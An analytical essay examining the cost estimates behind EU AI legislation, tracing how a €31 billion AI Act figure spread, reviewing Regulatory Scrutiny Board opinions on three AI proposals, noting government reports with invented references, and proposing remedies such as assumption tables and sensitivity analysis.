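In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, the American think tank that opposed the Act, wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act "will cost the European economy €31 billion over the next five years". The highest total in the table is almost exactly the same, but it is for a law covering all AI, which the Commission had considered and rejected.

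CEPS, which had led the consultants' study, objected in September 2021 that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17 per cent by all spending on AI. It said that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that even there the full 17 per cent applies only to firms that do not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS was defending its own work, but its published figures support it on both points. Mueller may have used slightly different inputs, since Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gives €10.9 billion for 2025, while the consultants had €11.4 billion.

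Mueller defended the estimate to Tech Monitor, arguing that sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy and that the consultants' 10 per cent was arbitrary. The consultants had given no source for the 10 per cent. But 35 per cent of €31.3 billion is €11 billion, so the defence supports only about a third of the headline figure. ITIF, the Center's parent organisation, excerpts on its website a Wired article in which Mueller said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", a fraction set at 100 per cent in the €31 billion estimate.

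Mueller had a better argument about the deduction. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that normal companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway. Mueller replied that, if so, the law was hardly necessary, and the official answered that the EU could not leave safety and fundamental rights to the good will of companies. Both can be right, since careful firms will pay little and the law is mainly for the others. But then officials can't estimate costs as if nearly all firms were careful and describe benefits as if many were careless.

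CEPS also pointed out that Mueller attributed the figures to the Commission's own impact assessment, citing page numbers that do not exist there. The figures came from the consultants' study, and the Commission had not adopted the 17 per cent figure. The mistake made the criticism look stronger, because the Commission itself seemed to have admitted the cost. A Commission official corrected Mueller. According to Tech Monitor, the official described the study as one requested from the European Investment Bank, but its title page names CEPS, ICF and Wavestone.

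Journalists then spread the number further. CEPS quotes a headline that put the possible cost at $36 billion, the same amount converted to dollars. Tech Monitor reported that AI investment would fall by €10.9 billion over five years, but in the press release that figure is the compliance cost for 2025 alone. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) attacked the think tank but also repeated its figure.

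News services, as well as campaigners, could omit the limit to high-risk systems. The headline of *EU*, a news item from the legal information service DataGuidance, gives the cost of compliance as "17% of total AI investment costs".

The five years covered by the forecast are over, and the high-risk duties did not apply in any of them. Firms that prepared early had some costs, but the timing error alone was enough to make the forecast wrong. The Commission's much lower estimate for 2025 was wrong for the same reason.

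### The same number in 2026

The €31 billion figure appeared again in March 2026, in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article for The Parliament Magazine. An editor may have chosen the headline, and the text below it neither repeats the figure nor gives a source. The figure probably comes from Mueller, because the article also warns that AI investment could fall by 20 per cent and that a small firm could lose up to 40 per cent of its profits, and both of those figures are in Mueller's press release. The trade association that Bonefeld-Dahl heads has its own estimate of €3.3 billion a year for the AI Act, which would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion.

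Two other figures in the article have sources but differ from them. Bonefeld-Dahl writes that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of between €320,000 and €600,000, and cites the consultants' 2021 study for the lower figure. The consultants had estimated €216,000 to €319,000 for firms of up to 50 employees, so the article uses the top of their range, rounded up, as its minimum.

The article cites a study by the German AI Association for the €600,000. The footnote lists running costs of €300,000 a year, certification costs of over €200,000 and staff costs of €100,000. If these are three separate items, they add up to €600,000, but half of that is a yearly cost, not an initial one. If certification and staff make up the €300,000, the article has counted them twice.

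### The minutes behind the documentation costs

Officials also reuse old figures. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission based its saving of €2,000 per small mid-cap on its 2021 impact assessment, which estimated the cost of documentation and user information at €8,000. That sum came from the consultants' study, where the two duties cost €4,390 and €3,627.

The consultants took their time estimates from the German government's standard table, which covers generic tasks such as filling in a form or holding a meeting. They decided themselves which tasks each duty involved and how difficult these were, and did not time anyone documenting an AI system. They priced this time at €32 an hour, then added €3,200 on the assumption that managing the records would take a twentieth of a data officer's time, because firms had told them that someone would have to do it. The €3,200 is 40 per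 cent of the €8,000. The consultants asked firms to comment on their estimates at a workshop and in a questionnaire, so the figures are more than guesses.

The consultants list 1,800 minutes for answering customers' questions in a column marked "per month", but add them only once to the annual total. User information costs €3,627 a year if the 1,800 minutes cover a whole year, but about €14,200 if they cover a single month.

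In 2021 the consultants estimated a cost per AI system, but in 2025 officials multiplied the saving by the number of companies, which assumes that each company has one high-risk system. A company with three would save three times as much. Officials also used the full €8,000, although in 2021 the Commission had deducted about a third from its cost estimates for work that firms would do anyway. With the consultants' deduction of 36 per cent, the saving would be about €1,275 per system instead of €2,000.

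Only €2.5 million a year depends directly on this €8,000. But the same German table and wage also went into the Commission's 2021 cost total for the EU, from which officials calculated the €68–204 million saving from the delay. The table's old time estimates therefore contribute to between a quarter and almost half of the official savings from the AI proposal.

### The price of a data-breach report

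The 2025 working document also contains a figure that is older than the AI Act. Alongside the changes to AI rules, the European Commission proposed a single website where firms could report cybersecurity incidents and data breaches. The document's table of current costs lists €100 to €500 for reporting a breach under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. According to a footnote, this figure comes from a consultation of small firms for the GDPR's impact assessment, "dating from 2012". The Council received that assessment on 27 January 2012, so the firms almost certainly answered in 2011 or earlier.

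The GDPR did not apply until May 2018, so most of the firms were guessing what a future duty would cost. In 2025, officials could have asked firms with seven years' experience of it. Out-Law's *Data protection reforms underestimate costs for business, says Government* also reports an early warning from the UK's Ministry of Justice, which thought the Commission had not properly quantified the costs to business in its assessment.

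More recent figures were also available from a European Commission panel in autumn 2025, in which small and medium-sized firms put the overall cost of reporting an incident at €500 to €35,000. The lowest of these answers equals the highest earlier one, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the panel's question covered more types of incident and more kinds of cost.

The old figure of €100 to €500 matters less than the table suggests, because officials did not use it to calculate the savings from the new website. They instead assumed that a report takes 12 hours at €36.50 an hour, or about €440, and gave no source for the 12 hours. The €440 falls within the old range, but this does not confirm either figure, because the range was only an expectation and the €440 rests on an assumption.

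To estimate the number of reports, officials used a survey by Cloudflare, a company that sells security services. They derived an average of 1.18 incidents per organisation per year, or 188,800 incidents across 160,000 organisations. If the website halves the cost of each report, firms would save €41.5 million a year. But the EU's cybersecurity agency collected only 1,340 incident reports in 2024, which would reduce the annual saving to €294,800. Officials published both results and warned readers not to add them together.

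The larger saving is real only if firms already report all those incidents, which they don't. They file 1,340 reports a year at €440 each, which costs them about €590,000. If the website led them to file all 188,800 at half that cost, they would spend €41.5 million, though the extra reporting could improve security.

### References that do not exist

All the documents in these chains exist. In 2025 and 2026, readers discovered several government policy papers that cited invented ones.

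Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations, and published the report in mid-2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, including references to research that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

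The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. If so, the recommendations did not depend on the references that were removed. Rudge noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never come from a particular source.

A school reform plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, published in August 2025, had at least 15 invented references, according to the broadcaster CBC. One cited a film called *Schoolyard Games*, and the same entry appears in a university's style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film. The education department promised corrections. Earlier that year, journalists at the American news site NOTUS had found seven non-existent sources in a White House report on children's health. The White House blamed "formatting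 issues" and corrected the report.

In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy that was open for public comment, after the news site News24 found that at least six of the policy's 67 academic references did not exist. He thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated references without checking them.

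In all four cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. Officials could have found most of them by searching for each cited title. To find the problem with the €31 billion figure, they would have had to read the study behind it, because that study is real and easy to find.

### How to check a chain

1. Write down the full claim, including the period, who pays and which version of the law it concerns. If any of these is missing, as in the 2026 headline, treat the number as unsupported until you find them.
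2. Open the cited source and look for the number. If the author gives no source, search for the number together with other figures from the same text, since people often copy several at once.
3. Compare the wording. Check whether a cost per system has become a cost per company, a maximum has become a minimum, or "may" has become "will".
4. Repeat this until you reach a document that gives no earlier source. Note whether its author measured the figure, asked people for it or assumed it.
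5. Count the separate origins, however many documents repeat the figure.
6. Look for newer data and for published objections, including replies from the people who produced the original figure.
7. Redo the calculation with the full range from the original source. If the policy looks worthwhile at both ends of that range, the errors in between matter little for the decision.

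## What the EU scrutiny board found in AI proposals

Some checking of this kind happens before the public sees a proposed EU law. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the European Commission's internal reviewer, gave six opinions on three AI proposals between 2020 and 2026.

| Proposal | Draft submitted | Board's meeting or opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 18 November 2020 | Meeting on 16 December 2020 | Negative |
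| AI Act, second draft | 23 February 2021 | Opinion of 22 March 2021 | Positive |
| AI liability directive | 4 March 2022 | Meeting on 6 April 2022 | Positive with reservations |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | 10 December 2025 | Meeting on 14 January 2026 | Negative |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, second draft | 25 February 2026 | In writing, undated | Negative |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, third draft | 30 April 2026 | Opinion of 8 May 2026 | Positive |

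Two of the three impact assessments for AI proposals failed the board's review as first drafts. About 40 per cent of first drafts fail across all subjects, but three proposals are too few to show that AI drafts are worse than others.

### The AI Act

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021) contains both opinions on the AI Act. In the first, the Board complained that officials had explained the legal form of each option but not its content. It asked on what basis they had picked four practices to ban and drawn up a list of high-risk uses. It also asked for alternatives to the bans, the list and the duties on firms, calling these "choices that policy makers need to be informed about".

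The Board also could not tell how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate, or whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. Fixed costs stay the same however much a firm sells, so they weigh most on firms with few customers. The Board asked how officials could reliably identify high risks in systems that keep changing, and how a list that could grow over time would give firms legal certainty.

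Officials resubmitted the draft ten weeks after the meeting. The Board was now satisfied with the options. Its one remaining objection was that the cost figures had no justification or sources. It wanted officials to add both and to explain where and why they had departed from their consultants' study.

The published assessment of April 2021 meets some of these requests better than others.

| What the Board asked for | What the Commission published | Met? |
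|---|---|---|
| How the Act fits with liability and product safety law | Three linked initiatives with a timetable | Yes |
| A fuller set of options, with reasons for discarding others | Five options and a section on discarded ones | Yes |
| Reasons for the bans and the high-risk list, and alternatives to them | Reasons, but no option with a rival list | Partly |
| Whether fixed costs could shut out small firms | Costs per system and a section on small firms, but a total without new quality management systems | Partly |
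| Costs for authorities and effects on competitiveness | A section on each | Yes |
| How to monitor and measure success | A section on monitoring | Yes |
| Sources for the costs, and reasons for departing from the consultants' study | Most of the sources and some reasons, but a final deduction that seems to count some work twice | Partly |

A "yes" here means that the Commission dealt with the subject, which is less than saying it dealt with it well.

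The European Commission only partly met the board's request for alternatives, and this shortfall had the most serious consequences. The Commission spent about 13 pages on its main option, requirements for high-risk systems, and four or five each on a voluntary label and a sector-by-sector approach. The options differ in legal form and in whether they cover some or all AI. The Commission did not compare its chosen list of high-risk uses with a shorter or longer one, so legislators could not see how adding or removing a use, such as recruitment, would change the costs or the harm prevented. They later changed the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices anyway, and the final Act bans eight practices instead of four.

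In response to the request about liability, the Commission said it would deal with compensation for harm in a separate law, which it expected to propose by early 2022. It proposed that law a few months late, but the law never passed.

### The AI liability directive

Someone who sues over damage usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. This is difficult if an AI system was involved and only its maker can find out how it reached its output. The Commission wanted to ease this burden of proof.

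The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a positive opinion with reservations in *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Officials had presented three options, but the first and third contained the same measures. The third only added a later review of the law, which the Commission could also carry out under the first. Officials had still scored the two differently, and the Board said that any difference in the scores lacked credibility.

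The Board also asked why officials had left out a complete reversal of the burden of proof, a stricter option that the European Parliament had requested. Under this option, the company would have to show that it was not liable. If officials thought this unrealistic, they should have said why.

The Board also objected to the baseline. The AI Act was supposed to make AI safer, which would leave fewer victims in need of compensation. The Board could not tell whether the support studies had taken this into account. Leaving out this effect would make the liability law look more useful than it was.

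The estimate of the benefits had a weak basis as well. Officials multiplied the part of the EU's AI market affected by legal uncertainty by 5 per cent:

Benefit = €10–22 billion × 5% ≈ €0.5–1.1 billion

The Board's document does not include the size of the affected market, but it can be calculated from the other two figures. The 5 per cent comes from a study by the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that new liability rules would raise the value of cross-border trade by 5 to 7 per cent. Deloitte looked at six products and services, including self-driving vehicles and robot lawnmowers, and assumed a package that included strict liability for some uses, meaning that the victim need not prove fault. The Commission's preferred option had no strict liability. Officials called 5 per cent conservative because it was the bottom of Deloitte's range, but Deloitte had estimated that range for a different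 policy.

The Board pointed out that the study had not modelled the options in the draft. It also found no good argument for the claim that businesses would gain more than they paid, especially as businesses themselves disagreed.

Officials expected the law to raise the cost of liability insurance by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year. The estimated benefits were about 70 to 90 times as large, but they are not directly comparable with the costs because they measure an increase in the value of a market, and companies have to spend money to produce what they sell there. The Commission's research centre used a better measure, welfare, for one product. It estimated that making claims easier would leave consumers and producers of robot vacuum cleaners €30 million to €54 million better off in total. If that is right, the gains from this product alone would exceed the extra insurance premiums.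 The law might therefore well have been worth its cost, even though the headline estimate did not show it.

The draft does not estimate victims' total savings. Officials expected victims to save about €2,000 per case on the cost of proof, but they had no data on how many people AI had harmed or how often such claims succeeded, because most of the products were not yet on sale.

The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022. It kept the third option, with its later review, and the estimate of €500 million to €1.1 billion. Two years later the Parliament's research service published a complementary impact assessment by Philipp Hacker, a law professor. Hacker found that the Commission had not fully explored the options, a problem the Board had raised in 2022, and had cut short its cost-benefit analysis, particularly for strict liability. He recommended combining strict and fault-based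 liability, and widening the law to cover software in general.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the poor assessment caused the proposal to fail. But the Parliament did not get a fuller comparison of the options until 2024, which left little time to use it.

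### Three drafts of the Cloud and AI Development Act

The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to speed up the building of data centres in the EU and to make the EU less dependent on foreign cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes these aims as consecutive stages of one value chain. Most of the Board's criticism concerned the second aim.

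The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains all three opinions. In January 2026 the Board found that officials had not established why European cloud providers were losing market share. The officials wanted public authorities to buy "sovereign" services, roughly those that foreign governments cannot access or interrupt, but had not clearly defined the term. They had also left out much of the cost of adapting.

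The Board's harshest criticism concerned the benefits. It called the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible" and told officials to make the economic modelling verifiable and to put a value only on benefits that clearly resulted from the proposed measures. The Board also asked how small European providers would become much more energy-efficient, and how EU-funded research would outdo the efforts of large American companies.

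Officials submitted a second draft six weeks after the meeting, and the Board rejected it too. Officials now admitted that some of their assumptions were arbitrary, including the future market share of European providers, the extra price of sovereign services and the amount of risk each option would remove. The Board replied that these assumptions appeared to drive the results. If so, officials had in effect chosen the best option when they chose the inputs. The Board concluded that the draft "does not adequately inform the decision-making".

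The Board's second opinion is "as a rule, final". The department in charge can then seek political guidance on whether, and under which conditions, to proceed. In this case the Board read a third draft, as it had for the pay transparency law a few years earlier. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the dates of the third submission and opinion in its annex on procedure, but omits who allowed another attempt and on what conditions. Presumably officials asked for guidance and got it. The European Ombudsman had criticised such gaps in the Commission's records months before.

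The Board approved the third draft after eight days, and the Commission proposed the law on 3 June 2026.

### What changed between the drafts

Officials changed little in the model after the first rejection. They wrote that they kept most assumptions because people in interviews, surveys and a workshop had confirmed them. The workshop was apparently held on 12 November 2025, four weeks before officials submitted the first draft, so the Board found the ratios implausible after participants had approved the assumptions behind them. Participants had also declined to confirm two assumptions. One of these was on energy efficiency, and the Board questioned it too.

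The second rejection had more effect. Officials replaced the single definition of sovereignty with four levels, and non-European providers can qualify only for the first two. Officials expect levels 3 and 4 to cover about 10 per cent of the public sector's needs. They also used new evidence to redo the estimate of the extra price, and added the cost of moving services from one cloud provider to another.

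These changes went further than a scrutiny body usually achieves. They made the proposal clearer, its costs more realistic and the law milder, since an authority can now choose a sovereignty level for each use.

Some objections remain unanswered in the published version. In January the Board had asked how officials set their target for European providers. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission still wants them to reach 30 per cent of the European market by 2035, up from about 15 per cent. In the main report, the European Commission calculates how much business levels 3 and 4 would reserve for them in 2030:

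€320 billion × 14% × 10% = €4.48 billion

The EU's public cloud market is forecast to be worth €320 billion. The public sector accounts for 14 per cent of demand, and 10 per cent of its needs are at levels 3 and 4, so the reserved business is 1.4 per cent of the market. Even if European providers have none of this business today and win all of it, their market share would rise by only 1.4 of the 15 percentage points they need. The rest would have to come from customers who are free to choose an American provider. Officials expect European firms' success with sensitive government work to attract such customers, but they do not estimate how many, so the Board's complaint about weak causal links still applies.

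*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Open Future, a think tank that promotes open technology, also supports this doubt. It analyses the legal text and concludes that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. Open Future wants a stronger law, whereas other critics, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory.

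### Savings of €21–61 billion

The Commission expects the preferred option on cloud services to save public authorities €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years and to cost them €4 billion to €18 billion. The lowest savings estimate exceeds the highest cost estimate by €3 billion, but both ranges depend on assumptions about what authorities will choose to do.

A significant part of the savings comes from joint procurement, in which authorities from several countries buy cloud services together. Joint procurement would be voluntary, but officials assume it will cover 2 per cent of public spending on cloud and AI in the first year and 20 per cent in the tenth. They also assume prices will be 10 per cent lower at first and 20 to 40 per cent lower at the end.

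A rough calculation suggests that the savings depend heavily on the price cut. If public bodies spend €44.8 billion a year throughout (14 per cent of €320 billion) and both percentages rise evenly, joint procurement would save about €8 billion to €15 billion in ten years. If the price cut stayed at 10 per cent, the saving would be about €5 billion. That would reduce the low end of the savings by €3 billion, which is the whole margin over the highest costs. The calculation ignores market growth and discounting, and combining the lowest savings with the highest costs is pessimistic. Still, the price cut is clearly one of the most important inputs, which the Board had asked to have analysed.

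Officials explain in the main report that they calculated a best and a worst case for each measure instead of carrying out a full sensitivity analysis. Readers can see how wide the range is but not which assumption makes it wide.

The main uncertainty about costs is how many services authorities will move. If all 6,400 public bodies in scope moved every cloud application that needs level 2 or higher, it would cost €86.3 billion, more than the highest estimate of the savings. Officials call this a maximum. They consider it more plausible that the law will lead authorities to move all applications at level 4 and about half of those at level 3, which would cost €3 billion to €15 billion.

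There are good reasons to expect porting costs below the maximum. The law would not oblige anyone to move an existing service, and authorities change providers anyway when contracts end. But the law works only to the extent that authorities do change providers, so a low cost also means slower progress towards independence. With savings of €21 billion and other costs of €3 billion, the option breaks even if porting costs are €18 billion, or about a fifth of the maximum. With the highest savings and the lowest other costs, it breaks even at about 70 per cent of the maximum.

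The Commission's summary table is less informative than these figures because it replaces euro amounts with plus and minus signs that stand for ranges. The costs to public authorities get two minus signs, which stand for €100 million to €5 billion, although most of the €4–18 billion lies above that range. The estimated savings under the milder, voluntary option are €8–17 billion, but they get two plus signs, which stand for the same range. Both errors favour the preferred option, the second by making the voluntary alternative look less beneficial.

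The table also gives "wider economic effects" four plus signs, meaning more than €20 billion. After the Board's second rejection, officials had stopped estimating in euros the effect of a higher European market share, and they describe these wider effects as difficult to quantify. The signs do not seem to count towards the totals, since the voluntary option has fewer plus signs for its total benefits than for its wider effects alone. In the text, officials quote a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that Europe could gain up to €480 billion a year by 2030 if it adopts AI widely and its own providers capture most of the value. McKinsey's figure is €375 billion if Europe adopts AI widely but still depends on foreign providers. Greater independence therefore accounts for at most €105 billion of the gain, and McKinsey was not estimating the effects of this law.

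The executive summary is even less informative. In it, the European Commission claims that the benefits outweigh the costs but gives no amount in euros. It also reports that public sector bodies support the preferred option. However, the few national authorities that took part in the survey-based scoring in the main report appeared to favour the voluntary option.

### Changes after the last opinion

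The Board gave a positive final opinion but still made requests. One was about the criteria, other than price, that public buyers would use to compare offers, such as whether a service depends on suppliers in certain countries. The Board asked why officials had set the dependency threshold at 50 per cent and how buyers would apply the criteria.

Officials responded by rewriting the measure. The criteria now reward value added in the EU, can play only a minor part in the decision, and apply only if the buyer chooses to include them. Yet the Commission still lists the measure as "mandatory award criteria". Officials left its estimated costs and benefits unchanged because they considered these mostly administrative, such as updating templates. That may be a fair assumption, but the Board did not review it, because officials do not have to resubmit an assessment after a positive opinion.

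The Board had also asked whether the assumed share of uses at each sovereignty level was representative. These shares affect how many services authorities would move and how much business would go to European firms. Officials said they responded by adding one clarifying sentence.

### Faults that recur

The same kinds of fault appear in all three files.

| Fault | AI Act | AI liability directive | Cloud and AI Development Act |
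|---|---|---|---|
| Vague measures | Content of the options missing | Eased burden of proof and strict liability not specified | "Sovereign" and "EU-made" not clearly defined |
| Weak causal links | Options not sufficiently tied to the problems | Unclear why differences in national law justify rules for AI alone | Link between measures and aims not substantiated |
| Incomplete costs | Scale of fixed costs and costs for authorities unclear | Indirect administrative costs not discussed | Adjustment and transition costs missing |
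| Overstated or unsupported benefits | No objection from the Board | Net gain for businesses not substantiated | Ratios "not plausible", later "over-estimated" |
| Untraceable sources or methods | No sources for cost figures | Estimates taken from a study of other options | Modelling not verifiable, arbitrary assumptions |

In October 2021, the Board found similar problems with the Data Act, an EU law on access to data. It objected to the unclear scope, vague options and poorly explained costs and benefits, according to Open Future's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a negative opinion* (2021).

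One cause may be that officials keep changing a policy after research on it has begun. The AI Act's consultants costed a shorter list of duties than the proposed law contained, and Deloitte modelled a liability package that the Commission did not choose. For the cloud law, officials scored the options partly with a survey about an earlier set of measures, which they warn later changes had partly superseded. Even a careful study could therefore produce figures that did not fit the final proposal. Vague measures make this worse, because researchers cannot estimate the cost of a duty that officials have not yet defined.

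### What the Board cannot do

The Board judges the analysis, not the policy. It could therefore give the AI Act a positive opinion without agreeing with the bans, and give the cloud law two negative opinions without believing that Europe should keep relying on American providers.

The Board reviews only the drafts that officials send it. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI without an impact assessment, so the Board had no draft to review. The Board also does not review the amendments that the Parliament and the Council later make to proposals.

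The Board's place within the Commission, whose officials hold five of its nine seats, also limits it. Pircher (2023), in *The EU's Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, therefore calls it "semi-independent" and cites research suggesting that member states would trust it more if no Commission officials sat on it. The Board's opinions on AI proposals show little sign of leniency towards colleagues, at least in the early rounds. Whether it was lenient in approving the third cloud draft is harder to judge. The draft had improved, but several of the Board's earlier objections still applied, and the Board had only eight days to read it.

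### The charge of bias

Pircher, a political scientist, wrote the study for LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for transparency in lobbying, and the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. She mainly criticises the Board for focusing too much on costs to business, and says it may favour large industries over social and environmental protection. She also objects that unelected experts work in private and hold a de facto veto, because a second negative opinion can delay a law and deepen political divisions. The Board gave four such opinions in 2022.

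Pircher recommends that the Board stop labelling its opinions positive or negative, and that the Commission abolish the veto and make the Board's documents easier to obtain. Her evidence comes from documents, seven interviews and selected laws that had drawn criticism, including those on corporate due diligence and minimum wages. Cases chosen this way can show how a bias might work, but not whether the Board is biased in general.

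The AI files partly support this criticism. The Board's only remaining objection to the AI Act concerned costs and their effect on small firms. It never asked for an estimate of the benefits, and officials who want to pass such a review will naturally put more work into cost figures.

The charge fits the other two files less well. In the liability case, the Board wanted officials to consider the Parliament's stricter rule, which would have exposed companies to more claims. In the cloud case, it criticised inflated estimates of the benefits of a proposal that many European providers supported. The supposed veto did not stop that proposal, which the Commission published little more than three months after submitting the second draft.

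Pircher also cites favourable assessments of the Board. In 2018 the OECD called it an example of best practice, partly because it applies broader criteria than any national board in the EU. In 2021 Senninger and Blom-Hansen analysed its opinions over time and concluded that it was an active and effective watchdog and that the Commission's departments took it seriously.

The cloud law offers some evidence for keeping the negative opinion. Officials kept most of their assumptions after the first rejection, but the second led them to redesign the central measure and count costs they had left out. They probably would not have done this in response to advice alone. But the public learned of these disputes only when the Commission published the opinions with the finished proposal. If it had published each opinion when the Board gave it, outside experts could have examined the disputed assumptions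 while officials were still revising them.

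## Remedies and the evidence that they work

Several remedies, such as publishing the Board's opinions earlier, would let more people check the numbers. Others would make officials collect better data. Most of these remedies are cheap, but there is little evidence that they lead to better estimates, let alone better laws.

### A public table of assumptions

The simplest remedy deals with figures that have no source. Officials would list every input, say where it came from, and show how far the result moves if it is wrong. For the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of the table could look like this:

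| Input | Value | Origin | Effect on the yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the AI literacy duty per firm | €1,000 | Officials' judgement, after a survey with about 36 answers | −€111 million at €500, +€223 million at €2,000 |
| Firms with ten or more employees that use AI | 222,750 | Eurostat | ±€22 million for a 10% error |
| Extra cost of complying without standards | 34% | Expectations of 15 or 30 firms | +€45–136 million at 57% |
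| Small mid-caps with high-risk systems | 1,250 | Calculation that seems to leave out a factor | −€1.5 million at 520 |

Members of the European Parliament would know at once that the €1,000 is the figure to ask about.

The Commission already tells its officials to document their assumptions in an annex, so requiring a table of them would mostly mean enforcing an existing rule in a more readable form. Compiling the table should take days, since officials already need the inputs for their calculations. But a table only makes errors easier to find. Publishing the formulas for the omnibus did not prevent the mistake about small mid-caps.

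### Releasing the model and the data

A table doesn't show how the inputs interact. For that, readers need the spreadsheet or the code.

The best-known success comes from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies with public debt above 90 per cent of GDP shrank by 0.1 per cent a year on average, and politicians cited the work to justify spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their spreadsheet and found that a formula had skipped five countries. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the average as growth of 2.2 per cent. The skipped countries explained only a small part of the difference. Most of it came from Reinhart and Rogoff's choice of years and weighting of countries, which the spreadsheet also showed.

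Releasing data and code does not guarantee that others can repeat a calculation. In 2015, Andrew Chang and Phillip Li tried to reproduce the main results of 67 economics papers. They succeeded for a third of the papers using only the published files. With the authors' help, they succeeded for about half of the papers they could test. Someone therefore has to run the files on a computer other than the author's before publication.

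In December 2025 national ministers asked the Commission to share the data, assumptions and methods behind its assessments, according to the Council of the European Union. They asked on behalf of legislators, not the public, because burdens can grow during negotiations and legislators can't update an estimate without the model.

The main obstacle to publishing the calculations behind an impact assessment is confidentiality. Market research firms sell the spending figures that went into the AI Act's cost estimate, and companies may refuse to answer surveys if competitors could identify them. Officials can often replace confidential values with ranges and still publish the formulas.

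### Sensitivity analysis on the inputs that matter

Since 2003, Circular A-4 has required American agencies to carry out a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with an annual effect above $1 billion. Officials have more freedom below that threshold and in most European assessments.

Sensitivity analyses usually change one input at a time, which can hide most of the uncertainty. For the AI Act, using either the startup study's estimate of the share of high-risk systems or the consultants' cost estimates roughly doubles the Commission's upper estimate, but using both quadruples it. Because the errors multiply, a reader who saw only the separate results would underestimate the worst case.

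A sensitivity analysis takes little extra work once the model is in a spreadsheet. Deciding who should choose the inputs to vary is harder. The UK government's three growth scenarios would have satisfied a rule that merely requires "a sensitivity analysis", although none of them varied the gain per task. A better rule would have the scrutiny body name the inputs and require officials to state the value at which their preferred option stops being the best.

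### Assessing what legislators add

The European Commission wrote in its April 2026 Communication on the EU rulebook that the Parliament no longer assesses the impact of its own substantial amendments and the Council has never done so, despite the 2016 agreement on assessing them.

The Commission proposed that the institutions first agree on what counts as a substantial amendment. An institution that wanted one would then estimate its costs or savings with a simple method, such as the standard cost model, and put the results in a short template. The template could also cover benefits, the groups affected, competitiveness and innovation.

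This would have worked well for the AI literacy duty. An official could have given the negotiators a rough cost range within a day, using only the number of firms that use AI and a plausible cost per firm. The cost of the duties on general-purpose models would have been harder to estimate, but even a figure per model would have given legislators more information than they had.

The Commission's examples of substantial amendments, however, all add burdens or costs: extending a law to small firms, adding compliance costs or reporting duties, and raising public spending. None covers an amendment that removes a safeguard. When legislators moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime in 2026, firms could expect to save money, and the people at risk were those who work with the machines. The definition of a substantial amendment should therefore include any significant change in protection.

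Bruegel suggests a joint mechanism that would apply the original assessment's method to amendments. That would make the figures comparable, but the new estimates would repeat the original's faults, such as pricing an average AI system at €170,000.

The Parliament has the staff for some of this work. As the complainants pointed out to the European Ombudsman, it ordered substitute impact assessments of the migrant smuggling proposals of November 2023, which the Commission had not assessed. The assessments came out in 2025, more than a year after the proposals. That is far too slow for amendments that negotiators agree in a single night, so a rough estimate on time would be more useful than a thorough one that came late.

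### Rules for urgent proposals

The European Ombudsman had criticised the Commission for calling proposals urgent without defining urgency. In the April Communication, the Commission listed four things it will consider when judging urgency: actual or expected shocks and crises, the consequences of not acting immediately, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The Ombudsman found the last too vague and still saw a risk that urgent law-making would become the norm.

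The European Commission described the procedure for exemptions in its reply to her. A department must say as early as possible which steps it wants to skip and why. The Secretariat-General, the Commission's central administrative office, passes the request to the Commissioner for Implementation and Simplification, who decides. The Commission records the decision in its internal planning system and explains it in the proposal.

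Records like these take almost no effort to keep, and they would have answered several of the Ombudsman's questions. But they don't make the decision impartial, because the Commissioner who makes it also promotes simplification. The complainants pointed out that no one else takes over when the request concerns a proposal in that Commissioner's own field. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, raises the same concern. It adds that the plans set no transparency or balance requirements for "reality checks", the discussions the Commission relied on for the AI omnibus.

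The analysis that replaces an impact assessment must now cover the problem, the chosen approach, the key impacts and consistency with climate goals. The Commission had promised the Ombudsman that the analysis would also summarise what stakeholders said, but left this out of the Communication. The working document on the AI omnibus would probably have met these requirements, except perhaps the one on climate, even though officials did not quantify the harm from delaying the high-risk rules. A more useful list would require officials to report the options they rejected, the inputs that most affect the result and, as the complainants suggested, what they could not find out.

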